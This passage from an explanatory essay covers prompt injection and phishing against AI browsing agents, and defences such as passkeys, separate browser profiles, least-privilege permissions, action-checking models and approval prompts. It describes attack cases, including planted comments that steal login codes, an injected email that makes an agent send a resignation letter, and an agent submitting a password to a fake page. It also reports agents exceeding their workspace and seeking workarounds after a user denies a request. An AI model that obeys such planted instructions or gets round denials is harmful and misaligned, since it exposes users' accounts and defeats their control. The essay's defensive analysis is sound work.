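Some of people's defences, such as the suspicion they develop after being deceived, have no good equivalent in agents. A model's weights normally don't change between tasks, so an agent that falls for a lure once can fall for the same one again. It could save a warning in its notes, but only if someone has built in that ability and the agent recognises that it was deceived. Notes can also contain instructions planted by an attacker.

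People don't reliably learn from such experiences either. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Much of this gap exists because some people click more than others. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that a click and the lesson that followed it together raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

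Some lessons worked much better than others. The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotions or mental shortcuts, or when it asked people to report suspicious emails. It grew slightly when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. Hydari and colleagues think that failing without consequences may embolden people. A real loss, such as the C$40,000 the Canadian officer lost to a hijacked account, probably changes how someone reads investment offers, but the study can't show this because nobody in these campaigns lost any money.

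OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison objects that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust. Fear of an awkward conversation with the IT department similarly gives an employee a reason to slow down, and an agent has no comparable reason.

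An unsure employee can also ask the person at the next desk, who isn't in the middle of the same task. Developers can imitate this by having a second model check the page. Even a copy of the same model can help, since in a separate test, models often flag an injection that they would follow during a task. But that check runs only where a developer has put it, while a person who thinks an email seems off can decide to ask about it even when no rule covers it.

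Reporting may be the biggest gap. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails and kept using it for all 15 months. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a lure reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would get 8 to 25 reports, the first very likely within five minutes. In the last five months of the trial, the reports exposed 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns. Of the reported emails that weren't part of the exercise, about half were harmless and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters, but an automatic filter handled most of the sorting, leaving IT staff with roughly 1.5 emails a day.

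A workforce in which a third of the people eventually click on a phishing lure can still protect itself quite well, because it needs only a few alert people to report the lure. A thousand copies of one agent don't have this protection, because if a lure works on the model, there may be no alert copy to report it.

The nearest substitute is central monitoring. Willison points out that OpenAI can watch for new attack patterns across its whole user base and block them quickly, although this comes too late for the first victims. This monitoring also covers only one company's product.

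Late reports can still be useful. In Lain and colleagues' trial, 6% of the untrained employees who had taken the dangerous step reported the email immediately afterwards. Similarly, Opus 4.6 warned its user about the fake login page just after submitting the password. The user could then change the password, but the warning would reach other people's agents only if a developer had built a way to pass it on.

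## Limiting what a deceived reader can do

Filters and training help only if they keep the reader from being deceived. Other defences limit what a deceived reader can give away or do. For people, the strongest of these is the passkey, a login method tied to the genuine site. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began recommending passkeys in 2026, and Biometric Update's *UK NCSC formally recommends switch to passkeys, reversing decades of guidance* quotes its advice that they should be consumers' "first choice of login across all digital services".

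### Why a fake page can't use a passkey

The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Passkeys*, an official guide from Northern Ireland, describes the pair of keys behind this method. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* outlines the login itself (FIDO2 is the technical standard for passkeys). Together with the check on the site's domain, the process works like this:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, their device creates two linked keys for that site's domain. The private key stays with the user, and the site stores the public key.
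2. When the user later logs in, the site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random value.
3. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the domain it is actually connected to.
4. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and opens a session.

Passkeys stop a phishing attack at the third step. The fake page has a different domain, so the browser finds no passkey for it, and the victim has no password to type. The attacker can forward a challenge from the real site, but the device won't sign it for the wrong domain.

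In its login guidelines, NIST calls a method phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". The Indiana students overlooked a web address that plainly wasn't their university's. A passkey would have protected their logins despite that mistake.

Codes that the user types don't meet this standard, because a fake page can collect the code and immediately pass it to the real site. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* calls all traditional two-step methods "inherently phishable", including codes sent by text message and approvals on a phone. It rates passkeys as at least as secure as these methods against every common attack on login credentials.

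A passkey protects only the login, however. It would not have saved the Canadian officer's C$40,000, because he sent the money willingly.

### After the login

After a user logs in to a site, the browser sends a stored token, called a cookie, with each request to show that the user is logged in. An agent in the same browser uses the same cookies. In the Comet demonstration, the user was already logged in to Gmail when the assistant read the planted comment, so a passkey for Gmail would have made no difference.

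A passkey could still have blocked the last part of that attack, the theft of a one-time login code for Perplexity. If the account had accepted only passkeys, there would have been no code to steal. But many services keep emailed codes as a backup, and an attacker could still steal those.

Passkeys and password managers also help when an agent lands on a fake login page. A password manager stores each password with its site's address and normally offers to fill it in only there. This protects an agent only if the agent can't read the password. In 1Password's test, Claude Opus 4.6 took a password out of the vault and submitted it to a lookalike page, which no check on automatic filling could have prevented.

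According to Parker, Google's agent in Chrome has no direct access to stored passwords, and the user has to confirm before Chrome signs in to a site. An agent deceived by a fake page therefore has no password to enter, unless the user has put it in the chat. Passkeys add a similar barrier because, as the NCSC explains, the software that stores them releases one only after the user proves their identity.

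### Keeping the agent away from the user's accounts

The Comet attack got around the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps websites out of each other's data, and other browsers had the same weakness. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents early that year. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to missing barriers between sites that hold separate private data.

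After their work on Comet, Chaikin and Sahib proposed four remedies:

- Keep the user's instructions apart from the text of the page.
- Check each action that the model proposes against the user's request.
- Involve the user before sensitive steps, such as sending an email.
- Separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts it by accident.

Keeping instructions apart from page text helps only as far as the model follows the separation, and the research on role confusion suggests that models often don't. Separate browsing works even if the model mistakes page text for instructions. Brave's AI browsing, which was still an optional test feature in May 2026, gives the agent a new browser profile with its own cookies, caches and logins. According to Brave's help page, this protects the user's existing sessions "even if other defenses fail".

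The protection weakens as soon as the user logs in to an account inside the new profile. Someone who wants the agent to handle their email has to give it access to their inbox, and an attacker can then use a planted comment to reach that inbox through the agent.

OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which, according to a statement quoted by Willison, ChatGPT ignores existing cookies and isn't logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. The company's security chief, also quoted by Willison, recommended this mode for tasks that don't need an account. He considered logged-in mode best suited to narrow tasks, such as filling a shopping cart, on very trusted sites. But a trusted site can also contain strangers' reviews and comments, and users have to remember to choose the safer mode.

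### What a thread summary needs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a public thread about washing machines, and one commenter has planted instructions in it. David C describes the worst case for any such system as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The table applies this test to the thread:

| Permission | Does the summary need it? | What the commenter could use it for |
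|---|---|---|
| Read the thread | Yes | Distorting the summary |
| Read the user's email and other accounts | No | Collecting messages, login codes or files |
| Post, vote or send messages | No | Sending data out, or spreading the lure in the user's name |
| Use stored passwords or payment details | No | Logging in or buying things |
| Save long-term notes | No | Keeping the instructions active after the task |
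| Open other web addresses | Only to include linked pages | Leaking data through an address |
| Use the forum login | Only if the forum requires one | Reading the user's private messages there |

The agent could give the user the same summary without access to email, posting, payments or notes. The Comet attack depended on the agent being able to open other sites, read a logged-in inbox and post a reply. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack as Brave staged it.

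The forum login is harder to remove, especially now that Reddit is becoming a mainly logged-in site. A separate account with no private messages would let the agent read the thread without exposing the user's own account.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's comment could then read the public thread, as the stranger can, but couldn't open the user's inbox. Bankrbot did the opposite when it treated text that a stranger had prompted as an order from the wallet's owner.

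### Limits on sites and checks on actions

Google's design for Chrome would set such limits separately for each task. Parker describes one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component decides which sites the task needs. It never receives web content, so a planted comment can't influence it directly. Data from sites on either list can go only to sites on the second.

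For the washing machine summary, the forum would be on the read-only list and the second list would be empty, so the agent could not post stolen data anywhere. If the user also wanted the agent to reply to the thread, the forum would have to move to the second list. A planted comment could then cause the agent to leak data in its reply, but only data from the few sites it was allowed to read. The simpler version that Google had built by December 2025 tracked only the second list.

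Restricting an agent to certain sites or folders doesn't ensure that it sticks to the task there. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than expected inside the workspace they were allowed to use. The study also notes that agents look for a workaround when a user denies a request.

Chrome therefore has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. After a veto, the main model gets feedback and makes a new plan. It can hand control back to the user if its plans keep failing.

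Brave's equivalent checker compares the user's request with the main model's response. Brave warns that planted text can shape this response to deceive the checker too. The Chrome model receives less information, which should make it harder to deceive this way, but also makes it harder for the model to judge whether an action such as clicking a button marked "Continue" is harmless or disastrous.

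Neither company gives success rates for its checker. Some figures exist for coding agents, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, software screens outside text for injections and checks each action before it runs. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each:

| System | Attack success with automated checks | Without them |
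|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The checks had little room to improve on the Claude models' own resistance, but they stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used browser tools made by Trajectory Labs, so it is weak evidence about either company's own browser products. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic's check still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after improvements, down from 12%.

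### When approval becomes a habit

Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites. It is also designed to pause before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does anything else with serious consequences. This protects the user only if they read the request.

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission requests, but most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

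The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, though it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

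Many people turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do, for instance because it named a script without showing its contents.

People do better when they get a few requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

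Their decisions depended heavily on how harmless an action looked. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. About a third let the assistant read private messages. The simulated assistant came up with these actions itself, whereas an attacker would choose actions that look like part of the task.

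Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison between the groups is imperfect.

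The "never" rules stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time. This favours removing a permission over asking about it whenever the task allows. For example, an agent can summarise a thread without permission to send messages.

Brave asks for permission only when its checker flags an action, rather than for each site, because it has found that people learn to ignore repeated, vague warnings. Anthropic's figures give this approach some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have read the plans more carefully, or they may have wanted something done differently.

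### A gullible employee or a confusable machine

OpenAI's 2026 article on agent design argues that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into doing what an attacker wants. One example from 2025 was an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about company restructuring. It worked in 50% of tests in which the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

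OpenAI concludes that developers should limit the damage from a successful deception, as companies do when they cap the refunds a support worker can give. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that is dangerous if misused. In the washing machine thread, the attacker can influence the agent through the comments, which it has to read to do its job, so the developer can remove only the dangerous capabilities.

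David C gives similar advice for a different reason, which is that models can't separate instructions from data. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks they can only reduce the risk. If developers build AI into most software without planning for this flaw, he expects a wave of breaches like those SQL injection once caused.

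OpenAI and David C both expect some attacks to succeed and want limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. They differ over how much improving the models will help. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, although it may not always be practical to use one. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

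The newest models' low failure rates fit OpenAI's expectation. But GPT-5.4 carried out malicious tasks almost as often when outside text imitated a user's request as when the user really made it. That looks more like an inability to tell who is making a request than like gullibility, and so is closer to David C's diagnosis.

A refund limit of $50 per employee keeps losses small if a fraudster fools one or two people. But if the same lure works on 1,000 copies of an AI agent with the same limit, losses could reach $50,000, so a company would also need a limit on total refunds.

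Limits can help developers detect attacks as well as contain them. David C recommends recording failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually have to refine their methods. If an agent tries to open an inbox while summarising a thread about washing machines, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer could learn of it from the record before a later attempt succeeds.

### Tasks that need dangerous permissions

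Strict limits can also remove what makes an agent useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI says the setting isn't intended for everyone. A stored copy may be enough to summarize a thread, but a user who wants the agent to book a flight will have to turn the setting off.

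Other tasks depend on access to private accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. Limiting which sites the agent could visit would not have helped, because the whole attack took place in the user's email account.

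Drafting a reply doesn't require permission to send one, so a narrower permission could have prevented the agent from sending the resignation email. But an agent that works by clicking in an ordinary email page can usually do whatever the user can do there. Protection then depends on checking each action and on asking the user to confirm the recipient and text, which even a tired user might recognize as their own resignation.

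An agent asked to answer all of a user's unread mail needs to read strangers' messages and send replies. OpenAI advises against broad requests, such as telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed.

Some tasks can be split between two sessions. A user could have an agent research washing machines while logged out, choose one, and then start a new logged-in session to buy it. This takes an extra step, but the session that can spend money contains much less text from strangers. It isn't completely safe, because the shop's own page may include customer reviews.

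### False information needs no permission

None of these limits prevents an agent from telling its user something false. Even if the agent is only allowed to read a thread and summarize it for the user, a planted comment can still make the summary recommend a bad washing machine.

If the summary recommends a fake shop, the user has to recognise the lure themselves. A blocklist may stop them from opening the site, and a passkey protects their existing accounts if the shop shows a copied login page. Neither helps if the user pays a shop that isn't yet on the blocklist for a machine that never arrives. The user may also be less suspicious than if they had seen the shop in a stranger's comment, because their own assistant recommended it. Linking each claim in the summary to the comment behind it would let them check the source, though many people probably wouldn't.
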